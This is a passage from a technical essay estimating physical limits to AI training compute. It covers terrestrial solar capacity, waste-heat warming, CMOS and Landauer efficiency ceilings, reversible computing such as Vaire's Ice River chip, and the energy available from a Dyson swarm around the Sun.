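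Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, to nearly 6×10^16 watts, or about 70% of the sunlight the surface absorbs. This would require panels several times as efficient as today's, covering most of the oceans as well as the land. Covering all land with today's panels would give an increase of less than 300-fold.

Solar power is still far below all of these limits. Panels generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That is an average of 317 gigawatts, or about two millionths of the sunlight that meets the Earth. Output has been doubling roughly every three years. If that continued, it would match the output of panels on 1% of land in about 22 years, and on all land in about 42. If output instead grew each year by the same amount as in 2025, reaching even the 1% level would take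 more than 700 years.

Such rapid growth would be hard to sustain. Silicon is abundant, but most panels today use silver for their electrical contacts. Covering 1% of land with them would probably take more silver than miners have ever produced, so manufacturers would have to switch to copper. Panels also wear out, and replacing 53 terawatts' worth every 30 years would require about 24 times as many panels a year as the world added in 2025. Data centers that run at night would also need storage. According to Ember, the batteries installed in 2025 could shift 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours.

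### Waste heat

A data center turns practically all its electricity into heat. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. The power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature (the Stefan-Boltzmann law).

The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth’s Energy Budget*. An extra 1% is 2.4 watts per square meter, or about 1,200 terawatts over the whole surface, some 60 times the world's present energy use. To radiate 1% more, the Earth's temperature must rise by about a quarter of 1%. Its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C), so the warming is:

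288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 0.7°C

The real warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Doubling carbon dioxide adds nearly 4 watts per square meter, and climate scientists expect that to eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. At the same ratio, 2.4 watts per square meter would warm it by nearly 2°C.

Data centers giving off 1,200 terawatts of heat could perform 1.5×10^34 FLOP in a year, 7.2 orders of magnitude above the reference run. If nuclear plants with steam turbines supplied the power, the figure would fall to 5×10^33 FLOP, or 6.7 orders, because the plants release about two joules of heat for every joule of electricity, and that heat counts toward the same 1,200 terawatts. The oceans take decades to warm, so a one-year run could exceed these figures without causing the full temperature rise, but people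 would be unlikely to build so many power plants for one year's use.

Fusion would reach this heat limit long before it ran out of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could release about 1.6×10^31 joules. At 1,200 terawatts, that would last about 400 million years.

Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. The extra warming comes from panels being darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express this as:

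extra heat = power × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s)

Here A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects and A_s is the fraction a panel reflects. If A is 0.3 and the panels are perfectly black, solar power adds 0.3 joules of heat for each joule captured, compared with 1 joule for fusion or fossil fuels.

However, the formula treats every joule a panel absorbs as usable power, so it gives only a lower bound, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight that hits it and turns 22% into electricity. On ground that reflects 20%, the panel absorbs an extra 10% of the sunlight, which is about 0.45 joules of extra heat per joule of electricity. On a bright desert that reflects 35%, the extra heat is about 1.1 joules. That is still well below the three joules from a nuclear plant, but it is about as much heat as the data center itself gives off.

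If collectors absorbed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including the 30% it now reflects, the planet would warm by about 27°C, by the same law. Using the full 9.3 orders of magnitude would therefore make much of the Earth uninhabitable.

### Does the limit depend on exponential growth?

Balbi and Lingam estimate how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing. They use two thresholds. Earlier ecological modeling suggests that a rapid warming of about 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42°C, so much water vapor would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans. They find that if energy use grows by around 1% a year from the start of industrialization, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

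Their climate model is very simple, but its results are reasonably close to those of a detailed one. For 1.2 watts per square meter of waste heat, a level projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36°C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in climate simulations.

One of their results looks wrong. They calculate that a civilization confined to such a planet could reach only 0.85–0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic scale of power use on which 1 stands for 10^16 watts. That range corresponds to 3×10^14 to 10^15 watts, which would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6°C according to their temperature formula. Their formula for the ceiling gives 1.1 to 1.2, so the power implied by the published figure is probably too low by a factor of several hundred to a thousand.

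Nachtrieb and Smith define the heat limit as the point where the Earth's surface reaches 100°C. The time to reach it is about 10 divided by the annual growth rate of energy use, which gives 1,000 years at 1% and 67 years at 15%. They take the 15% from the recent growth of data centers but apply it to the world's entire energy use of 633 exajoules. Data centers used less than 2 exajoules in 2025. Starting from that figure, 15% growth would take about 106 years to reach the limit, or about 114 starting from AI-focused data centers alone. By then data centers would use thousands of times as much energy as the whole world does today.

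Actual energy use is growing far more slowly. IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts the year's increase at 1.3%, or 8 exajoules. Starting from 655 exajoules, the table shows how long different kinds of growth would take to produce a given warming, assuming all the energy came from fuels and nothing amplified the temperature rise.

| Growth in world energy use | Years to 0.7°C | Years to 6°C | Years to 42°C |
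|---|---|---|---|
| 8 exajoules more each year | 4,700 | 41,000 | 350,000 |
| 1.3% a year | 320 | 480 | 650 |
| 2% a year | 210 | 310 | 420 |
| 15% a year | 29 | 45 | 60 |

The first two rows begin with nearly the same yearly increase, but their times differ by a factor of 15 for the smallest warming and more than 500 for the largest. The published dates therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that growth stays exponential for centuries. The heat needed for a given warming does not depend on growth. If energy use levels off at 100 terawatts, about five times today's, waste heat will warm the Earth by less than 0.1°C before feedbacks, however long it stays there.

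The heat limit also limits power use, so chips that do more operations per joule would allow more computation for the same warming. People could offset more heat by reflecting some sunlight with particles in the atmosphere or shades in space, although either would reduce the output of solar panels on the ground. Balbi and Lingam also consider moving energy-intensive industry off the planet, so that its heat would no longer warm the Earth.

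## How much more efficient can computer chips become?

Counting the whole facility's energy use, the reference run performed 4×10^11 operations per joule, so each operation used about 2.5 picojoules (2.5×10^-12 joules). Reducing the energy per operation would raise every energy limit by the same factor. Present chip technology can probably become about a hundred times more efficient. The thermodynamic minimum energy for erasing information limits efficiency to nearly eight orders of magnitude above the reference run's, though computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed that limit.

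### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all computer chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which transistors act as electrical switches. A piece of circuit represents a 1 when charged and a 0 when uncharged. Changing a 0 to a 1 means charging some transistors and the wires that connect them, which stores ½CV² joules, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit holds per volt). The wires lose an equal amount of energy as heat during charging. When the 1 changes back to a 0, the stored energy also becomes heat.

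*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects estimates of how much energy each activity uses. The table gives them in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule).

| Activity | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| One transistor leaking current for 100 picoseconds, about the time it takes to switch | 0.001 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| Storing one bit in memory | 10 |
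| Brief short circuit while a gate switches | 20 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |

The arithmetic takes 150 femtojoules, about 6% of the 2.5 picojoules the reference run uses per operation. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, about as much as 530 arithmetic operations.

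Training is affordable only because chips use each number many times after reading it. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes 2×10^12 operations on 2×10^8 numbers, or 10,000 operations per number. Reading each number from memory only once would add just 8 femtojoules per operation. In practice, the chip reads many numbers repeatedly because its fast on-chip memory can't hold a whole matrix.

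Chips that generate text reuse each number far less, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moving data dominates the energy used to serve language models. Data movement may also explain why some estimates of energy per operation are higher than the reference run's. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that a complete system uses 10 to 100 picojoules for one multiplication and one addition combined, compared with 5 picojoules in the reference run.

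Wires and the amplifiers along them also use 30–60% of the energy inside the chip, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a wire's capacitance per centimeter has barely changed in over a decade, so the wires' share has grown.

Leakage is current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off. With older transistor designs, leakage from the H100's 80 billion transistors would consume 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that the gate can shut off more completely. Ho and colleagues estimate that leakage from 80 billion FinFETs could consume as little as 0.01 watts.

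### The ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient a CMOS chip could become if designers optimized it entirely for energy. Leakage and short circuits turn out to be small, so the model has two terms:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

In the first term, Q is the heat from one transistor switching and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation. In the second term, which covers wires, C is the capacitance per meter, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. Both terms use the same range for N, on the assumption that one wire is charged for every transistor that switches.

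| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 2×10^-11 to 2×10^-10 farads per meter |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of N comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in a typical cycle. By contrast, the H100, a real chip, has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still ten times what a 16-bit multiplier should need.

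The lowest practical voltage is also a matter of judgment. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but their on and off states would then differ so little that correcting errors would probably use as much energy as the lower voltage saved. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts.

If every quantity is at the geometric midpoint of its range, each term is about 5×10^-17 joules, and the two together allow about 9×10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a lower average, 4.7×10^15 FLOP per joule, because in most combinations one of the terms is well above its middle value and makes up most of the sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

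That ceiling is for 4-bit arithmetic. The work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so Ho and colleagues divide it by 16 to get 2.9×10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits. The H100's peak is 1.4×10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The one-standard-deviation range is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

The model covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge and lose that charge as heat. It excludes optical connections, carbon nanotube wires and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which could raise the ceiling. But its treatment of wires is optimistic, because it counts only the short ones inside an arithmetic unit and not the long ones to memory. At the ceiling, a 16-bit operation would use 3.4 femtojoules. Reading a 16-bit number from today's memory would then take as much energy as 23,000 operations. To get near the ceiling,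 designers would also have to greatly reduce the energy needed to read memory, or use each number tens of thousands of times per read.

Newer chips have achieved little of this potential improvement. Blackwell performs 2.1×10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, 1.5 times as many as the H100, which leaves room for about a 140-fold gain. At 4 bits, the possible gain is nearly 600-fold, because Blackwell runs 4-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, whereas under the model's assumptions 4-bit arithmetic could use one-sixteenth of the energy.

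Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, saves energy largely by moving data more efficiently. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) attributes much of Rubin's claimed advantage to faster memory (about 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Blackwell) and closer links between chips. These improvements reduce energy use that the CMOS model mostly leaves out.

If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, chips would reach a 140-fold improvement in about 15 years. But part of that trend comes from computing with lower-precision numbers. From the H100 to Blackwell, 16-bit efficiency rose only about 20% a year, and at that rate the same improvement would take 27 years.

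### Are hardware gains nearly over?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on low-precision models, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. He reasons that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip must still move data to where it computes, and this gets harder quickly as the distance grows. He writes that a manufacturer could easily fit 10^19 FLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use it.

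In his account, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, designers have added features that each gave a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that copies data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Going below 4 bits would force designers to trade memory use against speed. He expects improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

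Dettmers concludes that AI developers have perhaps one or two years of scaling left. Steady improvements in AI require exponentially more computation. For years, GPUs improved exponentially, which kept the cost of that computation roughly steady. Without better GPUs, the cost must grow exponentially.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates utilisation at about 20% for leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3, and often below 10% for chips serving models. He also points to 4-bit training, and to clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs whose models had not yet appeared. The two debated the question in January 2026 on FirstMark's podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*

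Dettmers and Fu disagree less about hardware than the titles of their essays suggest. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the useful work per chip, and moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could quadruple it on Blackwell. Together, these changes could increase it 12-fold, or by 1.1 orders of magnitude, but developers can make each gain only once. Fu's reply therefore shows that some one-time gains remain, which is compatible with Dettmers's view that designers are running out of new ones.

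The claim that improvement ended in 2018 is too strong. Epoch AI finds that AI chips still become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Blackwell is more efficient than the H100 even at the same precision. Dettmers is more convincing about the source of the gains, since much of them came from lowering precision, which can't go much further. His point about memory is also a good reason to treat the 140-fold estimate as optimistic.

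His forecast for scaling does not follow from the hardware argument alone, because developers can also increase compute by spending more. Most of the growth in compute so far has come from higher spending, and developers' construction plans already extend to 2028.

The human brain is also evidence that efficient computing is possible at ordinary temperatures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that it does 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule as current AI hardware. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many operations to credit to a brain. Brains work very differently from CMOS chips, so although they show that more efficient machines are physically possible, they don't show that present technology can match them.

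### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat, whatever the computer is made of. A simple case is a memory made of one gas molecule in a box. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone has to force the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started.

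One way is to remove the partition, let the molecule wander through the whole box, and then push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A gas of one molecule has pressure kT divided by its volume, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume falls from 2V to V gives:

work = ∫ (kT / v) dv, from V to 2V = kT ln 2

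The molecule's temperature, and therefore its energy, is the same at the end as at the start, so all the work must leave the box as heat.

The same result follows for any memory from the second law of thermodynamics, which states that total entropy can't fall. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has entropy k ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none. Erasing it removes k ln 2 of entropy from the memory, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin (27°C):

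1.38×10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87×10^-21 joules

One joule can therefore pay for at most 3.5×10^20 erasures.

Physicists first tested the limit directly in 2012. Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon used a laser to hold a tiny glass bead in water in either of two positions, representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they forced the bead into one position. They repeated this many times and calculated the heat released from the bead's movements. Fast erasures released much more heat than kT ln 2, but the average approached that limit as the erasures slowed. Later experiments with nanoscale magnets came within a factor of two of the limit.

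Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that the limit applies when a computer reuses its memory. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could avoid the limit by never erasing anything. But preparing blank memory also takes energy, and at ten bits per operation, the reference run would fill more than a quadrillion one-terabyte drives.

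### From erasures to operations

Forethought converts Landauer's limit to FLOP per joule by assuming that each FLOP erases ten bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two inputs and produces one output, so it erases about 8 bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps. That gives about 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, 7.9 orders of magnitude above the reference run's efficiency. At this limit, the reference run would need 33 million joules, about the energy in a liter of gasoline.

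Forethought counts only 6.5 orders of improvement because it starts from the higher, peak-speed figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule.

We can check the figure of ten by counting the bits lost in a real circuit. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, give a rule for any logic gate:

bits lost = log₂ (number of possible inputs / number of possible outputs)

An AND gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it loses one bit. A full adder, which adds three single bits, has eight possible inputs and four possible outputs, so it also loses one bit. A half adder, which adds two single bits, has four possible inputs and three possible outputs, so it loses 0.4 bits.

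The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues use has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, so it loses 16 + 8 + 1.7 ≈ 26 bits per multiplication. The same circuit is the main part of an 8-bit floating-point multiplier, because a common 8-bit format has four significant binary digits and uses the rest of its bits for the sign and exponent. Handling the sign and exponent loses about four more bits, for a total of about 30. Adding the product to a running total with 24 significant binary digits loses about 23 bits, so the average for the two operations is close to the original 26.

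At 8 bits, thirty bit erasures per operation would lower the limit to 1.2×10^19 FLOP per joule. A common 16-bit format has eight significant binary digits, and its multiplier erases about 120 bits per operation, which lowers the limit to 2.9×10^18 FLOP per joule. Forethought's figure is therefore too high for an ordinary circuit, by a factor of 3 at 8 bits and 12 at 16 bits.

A better circuit could erase fewer bits. The 256 possible pairs of 4-bit numbers have 90 different products, so multiplication itself loses only log₂ (256 / 90) = 1.5 bits. The rest of the 26 bits are copies and intermediate results that the circuit erases. Rounding the product to fewer digits loses several more bits. Ten bits is a reasonable estimate for a circuit that avoids most of the unnecessary erasures, but it isn't a physical constant.

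The choice matters more for whole processors. Demaine and colleagues calculated that, on past trends, an Intel server chip's efficiency would reach Landauer's limit in less than 18 years if every transistor lost a bit in each computation, but in 59 years if only the 64 bits of the final result were lost.

### Why reliable switching costs more

A memory that used only kT ln 2 of energy to keep its 0s and 1s apart would be useless, because heat makes everything in the chip jostle at random. If an energy barrier of height E separates the two states, the chance that a random jolt carries a bit across is roughly:

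error probability ≈ e^(−E / kT)

With a barrier of kT ln 2, the probability of an error is one half, which is far too high for a training run. If about a tenth of the H100's 148,000 transistors per operation switch each time, the reference run involves about 10^31 switching events. Keeping the expected number of errors below one requires a barrier of about 72 kT, or about 100 times Landauer's limit.

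*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* estimates that the practical minimum energy per switch is about 100 kT, or 4×10^-19 joules. With 30 switches per 4-bit operation, this allows 8×10^16 FLOP per joule. It also notes that neural networks tolerate some errors, so a chip built for them could use less energy than this minimum. How much less is unclear, because an error in the circuits that control a program does more damage than a small error in one of a trillion weights.

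The table lists these limits by their distance from the reference run's 4×10^11 FLOP per joule.

| Limit | FLOP per joule | Orders above the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell today, 16-bit, peak, chip only | 2×10^12 | 0.7 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9×10^14 | 2.9 |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7×10^15 | 4.1 |
| 30 switches at 100 kT, 4-bit | 8×10^16 | 5.3 |
| Landauer's limit, 120 erasures (16-bit multiplier) | 2.9×10^18 | 6.9 |
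| Landauer's limit, 30 erasures (8-bit multiplier) | 1.2×10^19 | 7.5 |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures | 3×10^19 | 7.9 |

All the limits assume that the chips are always busy and that the facility uses no energy for anything but the chips. If utilisation, overhead and precision stayed as they were in the reference run, reaching the CMOS ceiling would gain only the 140-fold improvement in the chips themselves, or 2.1 orders of magnitude.

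### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything to compute. Given 3 and 5, an ordinary adder outputs 8 and discards the inputs, so the result doesn't show whether it added 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. A reversible adder would output 8 and keep the 3, which is enough to recover the 5.

Any logic can work this way. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the same gate again restores the original bits.

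A long computation made of such gates leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would take as much energy as erasing them along the way. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, solved this problem in 1973. His computer first runs forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the whole computation backwards, which returns every intermediate result to its blank starting state and leaves only the input and the answer. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker retracing their steps and removing all evidence of the journey.

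Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory for all the intermediate results. A computer can save memory by working in stages and running each one backwards before starting the next, but then it has to repeat some stages. Demaine and colleagues note that early methods for making any program reversible could square the memory it needs or increase its running time exponentially, which they consider too much.

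Methods designed for particular problems do much better. Demaine and colleagues give a partly reversible algorithm for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a network of n points, it erases about n times fewer bits than the standard version, with no significant increase in time or memory. The algorithm has the same structure as the matrix multiplications that make up most of AI training, although it takes minimums where they take sums. A similar saving for training is therefore plausible, but Demaine and colleagues do not demonstrate one.

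### Trading speed for energy

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the energy it stores as charge. Connecting a circuit suddenly to its full voltage wastes ½CV², however good the wires are. If the supply instead raises the voltage steadily over a time t, the loss is approximately:

energy lost ≈ (RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the wires. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The slower the ramp, the smaller the voltage across the wires at any moment, and the less heat they produce. When t is ten times RC, the loss is about a fifth of what sudden charging wastes. The supply can then lower the voltage just as gradually and take the stored energy back.

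Reversible logic is necessary here because the charge can flow back only along a conducting path, and the circuit has no such path unless it runs the computation backwards (*RENESIS*, 2026).

The energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) describes this as a basic speed limit on adiabatic designs and proposes escaping it by using the momentum of a circuit's moving parts. Running an ordinary adiabatic chip at half the speed halves the energy of each operation. Since the chip also does half as many operations per second, its power falls to a quarter. Two slow chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip for half the power, as Hannah Earley, a founder of the London company Vaire Computing, argues in FirstPrinciples. This approach suits AI because many chips can share the work. Cooler chips can also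 sit closer together, which shortens the distance data has to travel (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

However, the extra chips cost more than the electricity they save. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Using two chips instead of one to halve the electricity would cost $30,000 more and save about $1,500. Running chips more slowly saves money only when a chip's lifetime electricity costs more than the chip itself, so chips would have to become at least ten times cheaper relative to energy. That could happen if energy became the scarce resource and factories could make chips in vast numbers.

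Leakage also limits the energy savings from running circuits more slowly, because a slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation. Below a certain speed, the total energy per operation starts to rise again.

Heat limits the speed of even a perfect reversible computer, because it can only escape through the computer's surface. Suppose an adiabatic reversible computer of volume V and surface area A runs all its parts at rate r. Its heat output is proportional to V × r², and its cooling to A. Its maximum rate is then proportional to √(A / V), and its total computation, V × r, to √(A × V). An ordinary computer releases a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its total computation is proportional to A. Doubling the width, height and depth therefore allows 5.7 times as much reversible computation and 4 times as much ordinary computation. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in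 Physical Systems* (2022) derives a general bound for reversible computers from quantum mechanics and finds that it corresponds to this adiabatic case.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Michael Frank built reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s and later worked at Sandia National Laboratories, where he developed a resonator that can supply the gradual voltage changes that adiabatic logic needs. He now works at Vaire, which tested a chip called Ice River in 2025. According to Frank, it is the first chip to contain both reversible logic and such a power supply.

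Vaire's Ice River chip used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as the chip's adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple array of capacitors. These ratios correspond to savings of 29% and 44%, and the first matches the Science News figure. Before the chip arrived, Vaire's simulations had predicted a 50% saving, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*.

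These savings are only 0.15 to 0.25 orders of magnitude, less than one new generation of ordinary chips can bring. Ice River also used a 22-nanometer process, many generations behind the one used for AI chips, and ran at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of the H100's clock speed. It matters as evidence that a circuit made in an ordinary chip factory can recover more energy than its power supply wastes.

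Simulations suggest that newer transistors would do better. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) finds that, at reduced speeds, small adiabatic circuits in a 16-nanometer process use up to about five times less energy than conventional ones. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* cites a superconducting circuit that worked at 4 kelvin and released less heat than Landauer's limit, though it describes such circuits as highly exotic.

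Vaire hopes to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. That gain of 3.6 orders of magnitude would exceed the remaining room for improvement under the 16-bit CMOS ceiling. In April 2026 the company had only a small team and early-stage funding, and its chips were proofs of concept, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but engineers outside the company are more cautious. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had "a challenge ahead of them". Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

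Design tools are another obstacle, since engineers built Ice River partly by hand. *RENESIS* presents software that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and checks whether the energy recovered outweighs the overhead of the extra wires and gates. The paper recommends the approach for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, which fits AI training well.

### The limit on speed

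Reversible computing has no known minimum energy per operation, but quantum mechanics limits how fast any computer can run. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63×10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6×10^33 steps per second. The system must contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up, so the theorem limits FLOP/s and not FLOP per joule.

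At this limit, a switch that holds 4×10^-19 joules, the practical minimum for reliable switching, could change state 2.4×10^15 times a second. The H100's clock runs about a million times slower, at 1.8×10^9 cycles a second.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the theorem to a computer weighing one kilogram in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If all its mass took part as energy, E = mc² gives 9×10^16 joules, and:

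4 × 9×10^16 / 6.63×10^-34 = 5.4×10^50 operations per second

This is more than 35 orders of magnitude faster than an H100, although Lloyd counts single-bit changes rather than floating-point calculations. But nobody could build such a machine. Nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. Converting the whole kilogram to radiation in a one-liter box would produce a temperature of about 600 million kelvin. No known material could contain radiation that hot, let alone control it precisely enough to run a program.

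## How much could be computed with the whole output of the Sun?

Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Collectors in space could capture far more of it, and the computers they powered would not warm the planet. The Sun emits 3.8×10^26 watts, so in one year:

3.8×10^26 watts × 3.15×10^7 seconds = 1.2×10^34 joules

1.2×10^34 joules × 4×10^11 FLOP per joule = 5×10^45 FLOP

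That is 18.7 orders of magnitude above the reference run. The Sun takes about six trillionths of a second to emit as much energy as the reference run used.

More efficient computers would raise the total. Every row of the table except the first assumes that the collectors turn all the sunlight into electricity.

| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | FLOP in one year | Orders above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
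| Reference run, with 22% efficient solar panels | 4×10^11 | 10^45 | 18.0 |
| Reference run | 4×10^11 | 5×10^45 | 18.7 |
| CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9×10^14 | 3.5×10^48 | 21.5 |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7×10^15 | 6×10^49 | 22.8 |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3×10^19 | 4×10^53 | 26.6 |

*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives nearly the same upper limit, about 10^47 bit operations a second for a structure that uses 90% of the Sun's output at 290 kelvin. At ten erasures per FLOP, that comes to 3×10^53 FLOP a year.

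### Dyson swarms

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization whose energy use kept growing might eventually surround its star and use all its light. Astronomers could then find it by the infrared radiation it gave off as waste heat. Such a civilization would be Type II on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

Dyson meant a swarm of separate objects, each on its own orbit. He considered the solid shell that many people picture mechanically impossible. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains why a shell would fail. The star's gravitational pulls on the parts of a uniform shell cancel exactly, as does the pressure of its light, so nothing would keep the shell centered, and a small push could send it drifting into the star. The shell would also buckle under its own weight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a steel shell would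 be under more than a thousand times the compression that strong steel can bear. Making it thicker would not help, because its weight would rise as fast as its strength.

A swarm avoids these problems, but its members shade each other. If they follow random orbits and their total area equals that of the sphere they orbit on, they catch about 63% of the light. Catching 95% takes three times that area.

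### What it would take to build one

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) estimates that a shell around the Sun one centimeter thick, at the Earth's distance (one astronomical unit, or AU), would need roughly the mass of the Earth. Collectors could be much thinner. A sphere of that radius has an area of 2.8×10^23 square meters, so at one kilogram per square meter its mass would be 2.8×10^23 kilograms, slightly less than Mercury's.

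A complete computing satellite would weigh more than a bare collector. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes an estimate by Elon Musk of 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton. At that ratio, with panels that convert 22% of the light, satellites using all the Sun's output would weigh about two and a half times as much as Mercury.

All the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter together have less than 1% of the mass of the one-kilogram version, so builders would have to take apart at least one planet. Mercury is the usual candidate because it is rich in metal, has weak gravity and lies in strong sunlight. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes Mars as the manufacturing site instead, because it is easier to reach and has better surface conditions. Sunlight is weaker at Mars's distance, so a collector there would need a larger area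 than one at Mercury's. The paper puts the ratio at just over 23, but the planets' average distances imply only about 15.

### The heat problem

Like the Earth, a swarm must radiate away all the power it absorbs. If it radiates outward from a sphere of radius R at temperature T, then:

Sun's output = 4πR² × σT⁴

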